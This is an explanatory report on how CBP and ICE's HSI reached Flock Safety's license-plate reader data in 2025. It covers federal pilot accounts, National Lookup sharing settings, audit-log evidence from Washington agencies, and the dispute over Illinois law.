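# How DHS and ICE gained access to Flock Safety's license-plate network

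## How Flock stores, shares and logs plate data

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that supplies automated license-plate readers (ALPRs), cameras with software that record every passing vehicle's plate and appearance, along with the time and place. The technology dates from the mid-1970s in the United Kingdom, where it was intended to help terrorism investigations. Flock was founded in 2017 and is now the leading vendor in the United States. Its customers include police departments, sheriff's offices, stores, malls and neighborhood associations. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, put the number of Flock cameras at more than 100,000 in November 2026. The count uses OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers build, so it probably misses cameras nobody has reported. Flock's own figure, reported in Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), is over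 120,000.

Most of Flock's police customers let other agencies search the plate data their cameras collect. Records that became public in 2025 and early 2026 showed that agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had also gained access to this data. They got it through accounts Flock gave them, nationwide lookup settings, local officers who ran searches on their behalf or lent them logins, and automatic alerts.

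### From the camera to the database

A Flock camera takes roughly six to 12 still images of each passing car, according to a ZDNET article quoted by the research blog beSpacific. Software then reads the plate and identifies the car's make, model, color, body type and direction of travel, along with any damage, aftermarket wheels or bumper stickers. According to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR), the software turns the images into text, the text goes into a central database that Flock runs, and users query that database through Flock's interface.

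Flock calls the cameras and data that belong to one customer a "network". The company says each customer owns its network, and legally that may well be true. But Flock stores the records of thousands of agencies in its own system, where a permission setting determines whether a deputy in Texas can search a Washington suburb's plate records.

Flock keeps plate records for 30 days by default, but customers can choose another period, according to chief executive Garrett Langley in Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). In May 2025, a Border Patrol user searched for sightings from the previous November, which suggests that some customers keep records for longer than 30 days, or that users think they do.

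The system also checks each new plate against hotlists, which are lists of wanted plates. When a plate matches, the system alerts officers by text message, email or app, without anyone having to run a search.

Outsiders have had little chance to check Flock's system directly. UWCHR noted that Flock, unlike its major competitors, had refused to let independent security analysts test its devices. This account therefore relies on the company's descriptions and on logs that sometimes match them poorly.

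### One search, step by step

The advocacy site Have I Been Flocked? quotes a company figure of more than 140,000 active Flock users a month. Users log in to search, and Flock Safety's *Controlled Access for Everyone* says the system ties each search to a specific user account. But Senator Ron Wyden's office (2025) pointed out in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission that Flock did not require multi-factor authentication, a second check on top of the password, so anyone who had an officer's password could search under that officer's name.

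Once inside, the user enters a plate or a description of a vehicle, a time window, a reason and sometimes a case number. Woodburn Police Department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026), a small Oregon city's review of its months on the system, gives the clearest account of the different query types. An ordinary "search" accepts partial plates and vehicle characteristics, and it covers the agency's own cameras and those of agencies that have given it permission. A "lookup" covers a whole state or the whole country but requires one complete plate, so an officer who knows only that the vehicle is a white pickup with a roof rack can't use it.

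Woodburn released the log rows for Border Patrol, including one for a lookup on May 30, 2025, at 4:48 p.m. UTC. A Border Patrol user entered a single plate and requested records from the preceding 30 days. The query went to 6,384 networks, which had 84,334 cameras and other devices in total. The user entered "cic" as the reason, which the log doesn't explain. Woodburn redacted the user's name and the plate. Most of the other Border Patrol rows are of the "search" type and cover just as many networks because, according to Woodburn, Flock's trial accounts for federal agencies gave access to more than the lookup tool.

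If a camera has photographed the car, the user gets the images with the place and time of each. The software can also map sightings, identify patterns of movement and find vehicles that often travel near one another. A search usually returns nothing from any single network. In September 2025, 324,102 searches included Woodburn's cameras, and 1,077 of them, about a third of one percent, returned a result there. Woodburn had about two dozen cameras, and the same searches may have found the car elsewhere.

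The Woodburn figures also show that a typical query covers more than one network. Between January and November 2025, 4,734 agencies ran 3,318,618 searches that included the city's network, and only 306 of those searches were aimed at Woodburn alone. Non-federal agencies outside Oregon ran 99 percent of them. The log starts on January 15, but the city's first camera went up on March 3, so the 557,284 searches logged in January and February covered a network that had no cameras. An entry in such a log therefore proves only that a query covered the network, not that any data left it.

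### Who may search whose data

By default, only a customer's own users can access its data, which is the narrowest setting. After questioning Flock at length, Oregon Senator Ron Wyden (2025) wrote to Langley that most customers share their data more widely.

In one-to-one sharing, one agency lets another named agency search its network. Each link is in principle a deliberate choice, but agencies can skip the individual agreements by joining a group, such as a regional drug task force, whose members can all search one another's networks. A setting can also approve requests from nearby agencies automatically, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs*. A department's list of partners may therefore include agencies that nobody there considered individually.

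A customer can also share more widely, with every agency within a set radius, such as ten miles, or with every agency in its state. Woodburn's review treats Statewide Lookup as a separate setting, and the city turned it off three weeks after turning off the national version.

National Lookup, the broadest setting, opens a customer's data to every other customer that has switched it on. UWCHR found from Flock's documentation that a single checkbox activates it. Flock disabled the feature for California agencies in March 2025 because state law bars them from sharing plate data across state lines. Since August 2025, the company has also kept federal agencies out of both kinds of lookup.

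Businesses that use Flock can share their camera data with police. The police department in Yakima, Washington, had access to cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some of them in other states. Flock says the businesses cannot search police data in return.

The national pool grew mainly because of a reciprocity rule. An agency may search nationally only if it lets the other enrolled agencies search its own cameras. Woodburn's glossary calls the permissions "all-or-nothing" because an agency that turns off the national lookup can no longer use it to search other agencies' cameras, and they can no longer use it to search that agency's cameras. In August 2025 Flock told Wyden's office that 75 percent of its law enforcement customers had enrolled. Wyden attributed this partly to the reciprocity rule and partly to Flock's assurance to its customers that DHS had no access, which the company later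 admitted was wrong.

Langley defends wide sharing on the grounds that kidnappers, traffickers and missing people cross jurisdictions, and that joining is "a local decision." Departments do choose whether to join, but the reciprocity rule combines two decisions that a city council might want to make separately: whether its officers may trace a car across the country, and whether officers across the country may trace cars on its streets. Once a department joins, it can't control which enrolled agencies search its data or what reason they enter for a search.

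### What the logs record

Every search adds a row to the log of the agency that ran it. Flock Safety says it also adds a permanent row to the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. The Border Patrol lookup of May 30 should therefore appear in thousands of logs. These logs and a few related files are the main evidence about federal access.

| Record | What it covers | Fields | What it leaves out |
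|---|---|---|---|
| Organization Audit | Searches by the customer's own users | Search ID, user name, organization, number of networks and cameras, time frame, plate, reason, case number, filters, time of search, search type | Results; names of the networks searched |
| Network Audit | Searches of the customer's cameras by outside users | The same fields, but with user names and plates now masked | Results from the customer's cameras or any others |
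| Sharing report | One-to-one partners at the moment of export | Organization name, networks shared with the customer, networks the customer shares | Whether the customer is in National Lookup; all searches |
| Transparency portal | Whatever the customer decides to publish | Often sharing settings and a short public audit with anonymous user IDs, dates, camera counts and reasons | Results, officers' names, plates |
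| Event log | Changes to the account, such as new hotlist entries or new sharing partners | Time, user, type of event, item changed, details, event ID | All searches |

Newer versions of the two audits also have columns for text prompts and moderation. UWCHR and Have I Been Flocked? describe the Network Audit as a log of outside searches only, but Woodburn found its own officers' searches in it too. The difference hardly matters for a small department, because outside searches far outnumber its own.

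The most important gap is that neither audit shows what a search found. Since August 8, 2025, an agency has been able to limit its Network Audit to searches that returned something from its own cameras, which is how Woodburn arrived at its figure of a third of one percent, but the filter does not show which car or which street. The audits also have no field for the person who asked for the search. If a deputy looks up a plate because an ICE agent telephoned, the log contains the deputy's account and agency, and ICE appears only if the deputy typed it in.

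That makes the reason field very important. Langley wrote in June 2025 that the system requires a reason "every time". Wyden found that the field accepted any text by default, including single words such as "investigation". An agency could give its own officers a drop-down menu instead, but it could not require outside users to use one when they searched its cameras. Until August 18, 2025, an agency could also choose a setting that required its officers to enter a case number, and those officers then did not have to give a reason for searching other agencies' data. In Woodburn's log, the reason is blank in 971 rows, and it is blank or no longer than three characters in more than a fifth of all rows, so the field is a poor basis for counting immigration searches. Since December 2025, Flock has required users to pick a standard offense type.

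The sharing report does not necessarily list every network an agency can search. Renton, a city near Seattle, had 91 organizations on its list of those sharing data with it, yet its Organization Audit recorded searches of up to 6,511 networks. National Lookup would explain the difference, but the records that Renton and other Washington agencies released did not show whether anyone had turned it on. The report also shows only the partners an agency had when the file was exported. Yakima's police department released two versions dated May 19, 2025, and only the more detailed one listed Border Patrol as a partner. It dated that link to 6:03 that evening, so perhaps somebody had exported the shorter file a few hours earlier.

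### DHS, ICE and the agencies inside them

DHS is the cabinet department that includes Customs and Border Protection (CBP), ICE, Citizenship and Immigration Services, the Secret Service, the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration. Border Patrol is the CBP force that polices the areas between official border crossings.

ICE has two main operational branches, which its organization chart lists as directorates. Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) finds, arrests, detains and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. It works mostly in the interior, away from the border where CBP operates, as R Street Institute's *Understanding Federal Law Enforcement in the United States Part 3* explains. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) handles criminal cases such as drug trafficking, human trafficking and child exploitation. A search by HSI is a search by ICE, though news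 reports and police logs often name HSI as though it were a separate agency. HSI's place within ICE matters when reading Flock Safety's denials, because the company's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) answers "No" but also lists a trial account for HSI in the spring of 2025.

UWCHR cited reports that some 90 percent of HSI's investigative staff had been helping with deportations since January 2025, and the news site 404 Media put the number of reassigned employees at more than ten thousand. *ICE Eyes Major Nationwide Expansion With Up to 1,500 Analysts*, by Rahman and Gooding, reports that they included agents from child exploitation and national security cases. ABC7 Chicago's *DHS report finds immigration enforcement shift coincided with decline in fentanyl investigations* (2026) describes a DHS watchdog's finding that efforts against fentanyl trafficking fell significantly as ICE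 turned to civil immigration enforcement. A 2025 log row with "HSI assist" as its reason may therefore refer to a drug investigation or a deportation, and readers can't tell which from the row alone.

### Three doors, and how outsiders found them

The University of Washington researchers gave short names to the main ways into a network. With "front door" access, the network's owner has approved one-to-one sharing with the agency that searches it. With "back door" access, an agency's searches appear in the owner's log even though the owner never explicitly authorized that agency. In a "side door" search, a local officer with legitimate access runs the query for someone else, such as an ICE agent.

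Flock objects to the label "back door" and insists that its technology contains no hidden one. The researchers used the label to mean only that the owner had not knowingly given Border Patrol access. They left open whether Border Patrol had special access to the whole system or had come in through National Lookup after local departments turned it on without understanding what it allowed.

Nearly everything known about the three ways DHS and ICE gained access comes from public-records requests for audit logs. The main exceptions are Flock's own statements and its answers to Wyden's office. UWCHR sent requests to 48 Washington agencies in July 2025 and had reviewed records from 35 of them by October. Several records officers did not seem to know how to open the audits, which agencies can download from Flock's site in 31-day batches. Five cities refused to release their Network Audits, arguing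 that the reports were not public records because staff had never reviewed them. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run either audit and so had nothing to release.

Flock has encouraged some of this caution. Its September 2025 guide to records requests suggested that agencies consider redacting plates, search reasons and case numbers. Van Pelt reported in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, published by Have I Been Flocked?, that a company vice president advised customers to turn off nationwide sharing temporarily after releases had exposed other agencies' searches. Since December 2025 the company has masked sensitive fields in the Network Audit itself, so logs from 2026 reveal less than those from 2025. A search that one city refuses to disclose can still appear in another city's log, because each query is recorded separately for every network it covers. The log of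 Prosser, Washington, contains a May 2025 search by a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas.

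## The accounts Flock gave to federal agencies

Two DHS agencies had their own Flock accounts for part of 2025, so their staff could search without going through a local officer. HSI, the branch of ICE that handles criminal cases, had an account from March 3 to May 1, and CBP had one from May 9 to August 24. Flock calls these arrangements pilots. It used to offer them to prospective customers who wanted to test the product before signing a contract, so an agency could have a working login while Flock accurately said it had no contract with that agency. In November 2026, a spokesperson still called Flock the only major plate-reader provider without a DHS contract, according to *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026).

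### The pilots on Flock's list

The dates come from Flock's web page *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?*, which first appeared on January 6, 2026. As of January 27, the page had a denial and a description of the controls customers have, but no list of trials. By late March, Flock had added a list of seven, which it called a full timeline. The table lists them alongside the agencies that Senator Wyden named in a letter to Flock on October 16, 2025. ATF is the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and NCIS is the Naval Criminal Investigative Service.

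| Agency | Part of | Dates on Flock's list | Named in Wyden's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Justice Department | July 21, 2021 to July 14, 2023 | No |
| National Park Service (Tennessee) | Interior Department | September 17, 2021 to December 4, 2024 | No |
| ATF, Louisville | Justice Department | August 23, 2022 to May 19, 2025 | No |
| ATF, Nashville | Justice Department | February 2023 to June 23, 2025 | No |
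| NCIS | Navy | January 2 to April 5, 2025 | Yes |
| HSI | DHS (ICE) | March 3 to May 1, 2025 | Yes |
| CBP | DHS | May 9 to August 24, 2025 | Yes |
| Secret Service | DHS | Not on the list | Yes |

Flock's list of agencies differs from the one in Wyden's letter. Wyden wrote that Flock officials had confirmed in September 2025 that the company gave access to CBP, HSI, the Secret Service and NCIS "as part of a pilot earlier this year". Flock's list doesn't include the Secret Service, and the letter doesn't mention ATF, although both of ATF's trials ran well into 2025.

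*ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* (Cox, 2025) reports that NCIS said it had evaluated Flock's software and no longer had access, while the Secret Service declined to discuss the systems it uses. The evidence for a Secret Service account is therefore what Flock's officials told the senator's staff. The officials had no obvious reason to name an agency that had never had an account, so Flock's "full" list is probably incomplete. The dates of any Secret Service trial are unknown.

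The list also covers only trials. Flock Safety says on the same page that it has established federal customers, including national parks, Veterans Affairs hospitals and military bases. In August 2025, police departments in Illinois reported on their transparency portals that they shared data with the Postal Inspection Service, an Air Force base and the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings. None of these three is on Flock's list.

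UWCHR's findings provide a good outside check on the dates for CBP. It found Border Patrol searches in Washington police departments' logs from at least May 9 through August 24, 2025, and published those dates months before Flock's list appeared.

The check on HSI is weaker. Yakima's sharing report of May 19 labels HSI "[Federal] [Inactive]", which fits a trial that ended on May 1. But the report dates Yakima's link with HSI to the evening of May 19, in the same minute as its link with Border Patrol. HSI is unlikely to have asked for access 18 days after its trial ended, so the recorded time may reflect a bulk settings change or an update by Flock, rather than someone in Yakima accepting two invitations.

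### How the accounts came to light

Flock's customers knew little of this at the time. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that local police were running searches for ICE because ICE had no direct access. HSI's trial ended on May 1. In June, about six weeks into CBP's trial, Langley published his statement on federal cooperation, in which he insisted that sharing was a local decision.

The first public evidence of an account came from Loveland, in northern Colorado. In August the Denver television station 9NEWS obtained records showing that Loveland's police shared their plate data with Border Patrol. Flock replied that Border Patrol was not a customer or on the nationwide network. It described the link as a one-to-one arrangement and said it was still looking into when and how it had started. According to a summary in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Loveland Police sharing access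 to license plate reader data with Border Patrol*, Flock also said that ICE, Border Patrol and CBP had no direct access to the network.

This explanation was incomplete. One-to-one sharing connects two organizations on Flock's system, so Border Patrol must already have had some kind of account for Loveland to share with.

Denver, which had 111 Flock cameras, cut off Loveland's access to its data while it looked into the arrangement, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Denver cuts off Loveland’s access to Flock license plate-reading camera data*. If one-to-one sharing works as Flock says, Loveland's link gave Border Patrol access to Loveland's cameras but not Denver's. Denver still had reason for concern, because a Loveland officer with access to both networks could run a search on a federal agent's behalf.

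By August 19, 9NEWS had reported that Flock gave Border Patrol its own account, from which agents could ask police departments for access, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2025). Flock now acknowledged the program, which it had not previously made public, and its spokesperson said that Border Patrol had sent invitations to departments across the country and that some, including Loveland, had accepted. The spokesperson still maintained that Border Patrol was not on the nationwide network, in a passage of the 9NEWS report reproduced in beSpacific's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. Flock had earlier assured at least one local police chief that federal agencies had no access at all, according to a summary of the station's reporting by the campaign site Ban the Cams, *Flock admits federal immigration agents have direct access to tracking data* (2025).

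On this second account, CBP could search only the cameras of departments that had agreed, but the audit logs suggested much wider access. On August 25, 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* drew on data from police departments in Boulder, Colorado, and in Prosser and Chehalis, Washington. William Freeman, who created DeFlock, a crowdsourced map of Flock cameras, had obtained the Boulder records. They contained at least 118 CBP searches between May 13 and June 13, 2025. Each search covered at least 6,315 networks and 82,000 devices, according to the extract in *Giannoulias* (Miller, 2025), a roundup of press coverage on an Illinois politics site. One of the three departments told 404 Media that it had not known or understood that it was sharing data with CBP.

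The 80,000 figure is the number of cameras a query covered, not the number that had a picture to return. But every search was equally broad, which is consistent with the account having access to the entire national pool.

A state audit in Illinois uncovered CBP's access at almost the same time. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias had ordered the audit in June, after a Texas sheriff's office searching for a woman who had had an abortion queried cameras in several states, including those of Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb. Mount Prospect's police chief said he had not known that his department had opted into wider sharing, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data*. The auditors sampled 12 local law enforcement agencies and found that CBP had gained access to Illinois data and that Flock lacked proper safeguards on sharing. Giannoulias ordered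 Flock to cut off CBP's access, according to the announcement printed in Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. His office would not name the 12 agencies, so outsiders can't check the finding against their logs.

Giannoulias announced the result on August 25, the day of 404 Media's report. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), wrote in *Ensuring Local Compliance* the same day that some of the company's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". He acknowledged limited pilots with CBP and HSI, which he said were meant to help the agencies combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. He also admitted that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users that would keep them within local laws.

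Langley said Flock had paused "all ongoing federal pilots" the week before. According to the company's later list, only one was still running by then, because ATF's Nashville trial had ended in June and HSI's in May. Press reports at the time, however, described both the CBP and HSI programs as newly on hold.

The company also said it was unaware of any immigration-related searches by the two agencies, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSB-TV. Washington's logs contradict this. UWCHR found that dozens of Border Patrol users had searched local networks, and the reasons they entered included "immigration" as well as "narcotics trafficking" and "money laundering". Others entered "USBP", "targeting" or "investigation", which are too vague to show why they were searching. Langley wrote that Flock had reviewed the same audit logs its customers use, so the company could have seen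 these entries.

How Flock came to deny a program it was running is still in dispute. Giannoulias said company leadership had been unaware of the CBP trial. Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, called the denial a communication error and said some people at the company knew about the trial while others did not (Markoff, Tressel and Jones, 2025, *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*). The spokesperson's uncertainty about how the Loveland link began fits that explanation. But according to Flock's own list, the company had been running federal trials continuously since July 2021, so giving a federal agency an account can hardly have been a new idea to its managers.

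Senator Wyden wrote in October that Flock had "deceived" its law enforcement customers. Flock had already told his office that an "internal miscommunication" led it to wrongly tell customers that it had no relationship with DHS.

Wyden's October letter added the Secret Service and NCIS to the agencies Langley had named in August. It also gave Flock's own estimate of the searches during the pilot, about 200 by CBP and 175 by HSI. In July, Wyden had announced that Flock would add privacy protections for people in Oregon. In the October letter, he withdrew that endorsement and recommended that communities with Flock cameras reconsider having them.

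### How a pilot account worked

Flock began a pilot by setting up the agency as an organization on its system, much as it would a police department, and giving individual agents logins. The agency could then look up other organizations and ask for one-to-one sharing. Once an administrator at a police department accepted, the agency's name appeared in that department's sharing report.

A department that checked its sharing report had a fair chance of noticing Border Patrol. In July 2025, a month before Langley promised that Flock would mark federal users clearly, the report for Arlington, Washington, listed "US Border Patrol [Federal]." But the report included hundreds of organizations from around the country, so an administrator would have had to read down the list to find the entry. At least eight Washington agencies turned on this kind of sharing with Border Patrol in 2025.

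Invitations alone can't account for searches of more than 6,000 networks. Nearly every department on the national network would have had to accept an invitation from Border Patrol, some of them within the four days between the start of the trial on May 9 and the first of the searches in Boulder's log. Boulder had not accepted one. According to City of Boulder's *Flock Safety*, the city's police department has no agreement with Border Patrol for Flock searches and turned off National Lookup in June 2025. That setting was therefore on for at least part of the period from mid-May to mid-June when the logged searches took place.

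The simplest explanation is that CBP's account could use National Lookup. Wyden wrote that it could, and Flock Safety says that in August 2025 it "removed" all federal organizations from the statewide and national lookup networks, which implies that they had been on them. The spokesperson's statement that Border Patrol was not on the nationwide network was therefore wrong, or relied on a narrow meaning of "network" that the company didn't explain.

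National Lookup made a department's consent much less specific. A police chief who accepted an invitation from Border Patrol had approved that specific agency. But a chief who turned on National Lookup in 2023, for example, did not have to approve a federal agency that Flock added to the pool two years later. Flock added a warning to the enrollment screen in April 2025, but departments that had already enrolled did not need to visit that screen again.

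ATF seems to have gained access through the same kind of setting. Police in Mountain View, California, discovered in early 2026 that a nationwide setting had given ATF and other federal agencies access to their data without the city's permission and in violation of state law, according to a City of Berkeley (2026) document on surveillance technology.

AP's *Border Patrol monitors US drivers and detains Americans for ‘suspicious’ travel* reported in November 2025, citing documents, that Border Patrol for a time had access through Flock to at least 1,600 plate readers in 22 states, a small fraction of the other count of 80,000. Both figures could be right if AP's documents covered only departments that had accepted one-to-one sharing, while the logs also captured searches through National Lookup, although AP's "at least" leaves room for other explanations. CBP told AP that its use of plate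 readers follows a strict policy framework but would not describe specific operations, citing national security, PBS reported.

### The Illinois law and Flock's objection

Giannoulias called CBP's access "a clear violation of the state law". A spokesperson told Adams (2025), in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, that Flock disagreed with this legal conclusion. The wording of the law makes the violation less clear than Giannoulias said.

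The Illinois General Assembly's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions*, which took effect on January 1, 2024, applies to people and entities that own or operate plate readers. They may not share plate data with "any state or local jurisdiction" for the purpose of enforcing a law that interferes with reproductive health care or that permits the detention or investigation of people based on their immigration status. Before sharing data with an out-of-state law enforcement agency, they must also obtain a written declaration that the agency won't use it in those ways.

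CBP is neither a state nor a local jurisdiction. The requirement for a written declaration raises a similar problem, because the law defines a law enforcement agency as a state or local agency, a unit of local government or a private entity that enforces state, county or municipal laws or manages people in custody. Read literally, both provisions may not cover the federal government at all. Giannoulias, who had championed the bill, said its purpose was to prevent this kind of sharing. His argument has some force, because federal agencies do most of the country's immigration enforcement, and a ban that left them out would stop a Texas sheriff but not Border Patrol. A court would have to decide how far that purpose can broaden the law's wording.

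The legality of the sharing also depends on its purpose. The AP report in Miller's roundup noted that Giannoulias did not say CBP had used Illinois data for immigration enforcement. Flock's side suggested to Illinois Times that CBP might have been investigating human trafficking or some other matter apart from civil immigration. That is possible for any single search. But Border Patrol users typed "immigration" into searches recorded in Washington's logs, and a query sent to thousands of networks across the country very probably covered cameras in Illinois too.

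In a further defense, Haley said the federal agencies had to attest that they would not use the data for prohibited purposes. Flock had built an attestation for Illinois into its software in June 2024. Such an attestation might satisfy the requirement for a declaration, if that requirement applies to CBP. It would not prevent a Border Patrol agent from running an immigration search afterwards, and Langley had already conceded that Flock had no separate controls for federal users.

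It is also unclear who would be liable. Giannoulias accused Flock, but the law applies to whoever "owns or operates" the reader, which could mean the company, the police department or both. Flock's usual position is that customers own their data and decide who sees it. If a court accepted that, police departments that did not know CBP was searching their cameras might be liable for any violation.

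The Illinois law sets no specific penalty, so the state had no quick way to settle any of this. Giannoulias's office said in August 2025 that it was investigating and had spoken with the state attorney general, while Flock said it knew of no investigation. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5151* (2026), a bill filed in February, would create penalties and let individuals sue, but the House sent it back to the Rules Committee on April 17.

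Ending Flock's pilot did not end CBP's access to plate-reader data in Illinois. Within weeks of the Flock announcement, Giannoulias's office discovered that police in Forest Park, another Chicago suburb, were sharing data with CBP through a Motorola Solutions system, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

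### Whether ICE had direct access

Flock's page says, in the present tense, that ICE "does not have direct access to Flock cameras, systems, or data". This would have been false in March and April 2025, because HSI's staff, who work for ICE, had their own login.

HSI used its account to search cameras well outside the places one might expect for a small trial, including in Spokane County, in eastern Washington. The county released a log of searches of its cameras from January 1 to June 23, 2025. Border Patrol made 186 of the searches and HSI's account made 182, slightly more than the roughly 175 that Flock reported to Wyden for the whole pilot. Some HSI users entered "Human trafficking" or a case number. RANGE Media's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* found that many gave no case number and entered something vague, such as "investigative" or "officer safety".

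That October, Sheriff John Nowels told a local newspaper that agencies such as Border Patrol and ICE did not have immediate access to the county's data. The log shows that Border Patrol had been searching the data directly a few months before. Nowels's office could not tell RANGE Media exactly when it had turned off National Lookup, so the sheriff may have been describing the settings at the time.

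Cox called the distinction between HSI, which investigates crimes, and ERO, which handles deportations, largely meaningless by 2025 because so many HSI agents had moved to deportation work. That weakens one possible defense of Flock's denial, which is to treat HSI as separate from ICE. The shift doesn't prove that HSI used its Flock account for deportations, and search reasons like "investigative" are too vague to show what most of the searches were for. But whether ICE had access doesn't depend on how it used the account.

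Flock has since qualified its denial. In late January 2026, the company said that ICE had no direct access. The March version adds an exception for cases in which the agencies that control the data "expressly and deliberately allow it". That exception would cover a department that accepted a one-to-one request from HSI. It fits departments on National Lookup poorly, because many of them had enrolled before HSI had an account, and Flock was telling its customers that DHS had no access.

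In August 2025, Flock's spokesperson told 9NEWS that ICE, Border Patrol and CBP had no direct access. CBP agents were still searching the network at the time, so the statement was wrong about CBP. It was correct about HSI, whose trial had ended more than three months earlier. According to Flock's list, no DHS agency had a trial account between May 1 and May 9, 2025, and none has had one since August 24.

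## Searches through nationwide and statewide lookup

Any federal agency whose account Flock let into the national pool could search the cameras of every department on National Lookup, whether or not the department had approved that agency. The department's sharing report did not list the agency, and the agency's searches showed up only in the Network Audit, which someone had to download and read. Statewide Lookup carried the same risk within one state.

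To find searches of this kind, a researcher must compare two files from the same department, the list of agencies it approved and the log of agencies that searched its cameras. An agency that appears only in the log probably searched the cameras without the department's specific approval. UWCHR made this comparison across Washington State for its October 2025 study.

### What the Washington logs showed

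UWCHR asked each of the 48 agencies for its Organization Audit, Network Audit and sharing report. To get comparable files, it modeled its requests on Rose Terse's, which had already obtained logs from several Washington departments. Refusals and delays left gaps in the 35 sets of records it reviewed, and the study's appendix covers both a sharing report and a Network Audit for only 21 agencies.

At least eight agencies had Border Patrol as a one-to-one partner at some point in 2025: the Benton County Sheriff's Office and the police in Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima. Six of them released Network Audits, all of which contained Border Patrol searches.

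Border Patrol also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments whose sharing reports did not list Border Patrol: Black Diamond, Centralia, Chehalis, East Wenatchee, Eatonville, Ellensburg, Grandview, Mukilteo, Prosser and Renton. Its searches also appear in the logs of the Yakima County Sheriff's Office, which had not yet released its sharing report, bringing the total to 17 agencies. The searches became more frequent from May and peaked in July and August.

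The figure of 17 comes directly from the logs. Which agencies approved Border Patrol is less certain, because a sharing report lists only the partners on the day it was exported. The report that Yakima's police exported on August 30, six days after CBP's trial ended, did not list Border Patrol. A department that accepted an invitation in June and exported its report in September could therefore look as if it had never agreed.

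Approval doesn't explain all of the searches, even at departments that gave it. Yakima's report dates its link with Border Patrol to May 19, but its log shows earlier Border Patrol searches. Police in Auburn and Lakewood, which both had Border Patrol on their lists, said they had never given it permission and learned of the searches from the researchers, according to *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*, a Seattle Times report reprinted by Government Technology. An employee may have accepted the request and forgotten it, or the departments may have been using the setting that accepts some requests automatically.

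### The agencies that Border Patrol did not search

Only three agencies' logs had no Border Patrol searches and no immigration-related searches by other police: the Kittitas County Sheriff's Office and the police in Mount Vernon and Olympia. UWCHR suggested that all three gave access only to agencies in Washington. Its appendix supports this for Mount Vernon and Olympia but not for Kittitas County, as these eight agencies' entries show.

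| Agency | Border Patrol on sharing report | Out-of-state partners on sharing report | Period of Network Audit | Border Patrol searches in audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenatchee police | Yes | Yes | January to August 2025 | Yes |
| Renton police | No | No | January to August 2025 | Yes |
| Prosser police | No | No | December 2024 to May 2025 | Yes |
| Douglas County sheriff | No | Yes | March to July 2025 | No |
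| Kittitas County sheriff | No | Yes | June 29 to July 30, 2025 | No |
| Lynnwood police | No | No | July to mid-August 2025 | No |
| Mount Vernon police | No | No | January to July 2025 | No |
| Olympia police | No | No | January to July 2025 | No |

Kittitas County shared with out-of-state partners and the Postal Inspection Service, and it released only a month of searches. Renton and Prosser listed no out-of-state partners, yet Border Patrol searched both, so a short list of local partners did not prevent such searches. National Lookup could explain the pattern better, since a department can have it on without any out-of-state agency appearing on its sharing report.

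### Two explanations for the unapproved searches

UWCHR left open whether Border Patrol had reached the ten departments' data through National Lookup or through special access to Flock's whole system. 404 Media had suggested special access, because it saw no practical difference between Flock's nationwide network and the cameras CBP could search.

The Network Audits that Washington agencies released identify the agency that ran each search, but not the sharing permission that gave it access. UWCHR also received no records showing whether a department had turned on National Lookup.

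Renton's officers could search 6,511 networks, far more than the 91 organizations on its list. The difference reflects how widely Renton could search, not how many agencies searched Renton. But under Flock's reciprocity rule, Renton could search the national pool only by opening its own cameras to it, so it had almost certainly enrolled in nationwide lookup.

All but two of the agencies whose records allowed the comparison had the same mismatch. There were also mismatches in the other direction, with many Network Audits containing thousands of searches by organizations listed on neither the department's sharing report nor its transparency portal. Statewide lookup could explain some of this, but not a search of 6,511 networks, since UWCHR cited an estimate that only about 90 cities, counties and tribal governments in Washington used Flock.

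Events after the study came out also point to National Lookup. Renton and Auburn turned the setting off that week, so it must have been on until then. Renton's deputy chief, Ryan Rutledge, said his department was among thousands whose data Border Patrol had accessed in "blanket searches". In Syracuse, New York, police said Flock had told them that CBP's searches had included their cameras before June. The department had no agreement with CBP and said the searches came through National Lookup.

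Logs from Mount Vernon and Olympia are evidence that Flock did not give Border Patrol access to every department's network. The logs cover roughly the first two and a half months of CBP's trial and contain no Border Patrol searches. Border Patrol was querying more than 6,000 networks at a time, so if it could have searched every department in the country, it would very likely have searched these two.

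Flock has estimated that 75 percent of its 5,000 law enforcement customers take part in National Lookup, according to the Ventura County Sheriff's Office's *Flock Safety Automated License Plate Readers and Data Security* (2026). That would be 3,750 agencies, far fewer than the 6,384 networks in the Border Patrol query that Woodburn released. Some customers may have several networks, or the count may include private businesses, which UWCHR could not determine. But Renton's searches covered slightly more networks than Border Patrol's, so the higher count is not evidence that Border Patrol had special access.

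National Lookup is therefore the more likely explanation, at least for Renton. The evidence for the other nine departments is indirect, and none of it shows who turned the setting on.

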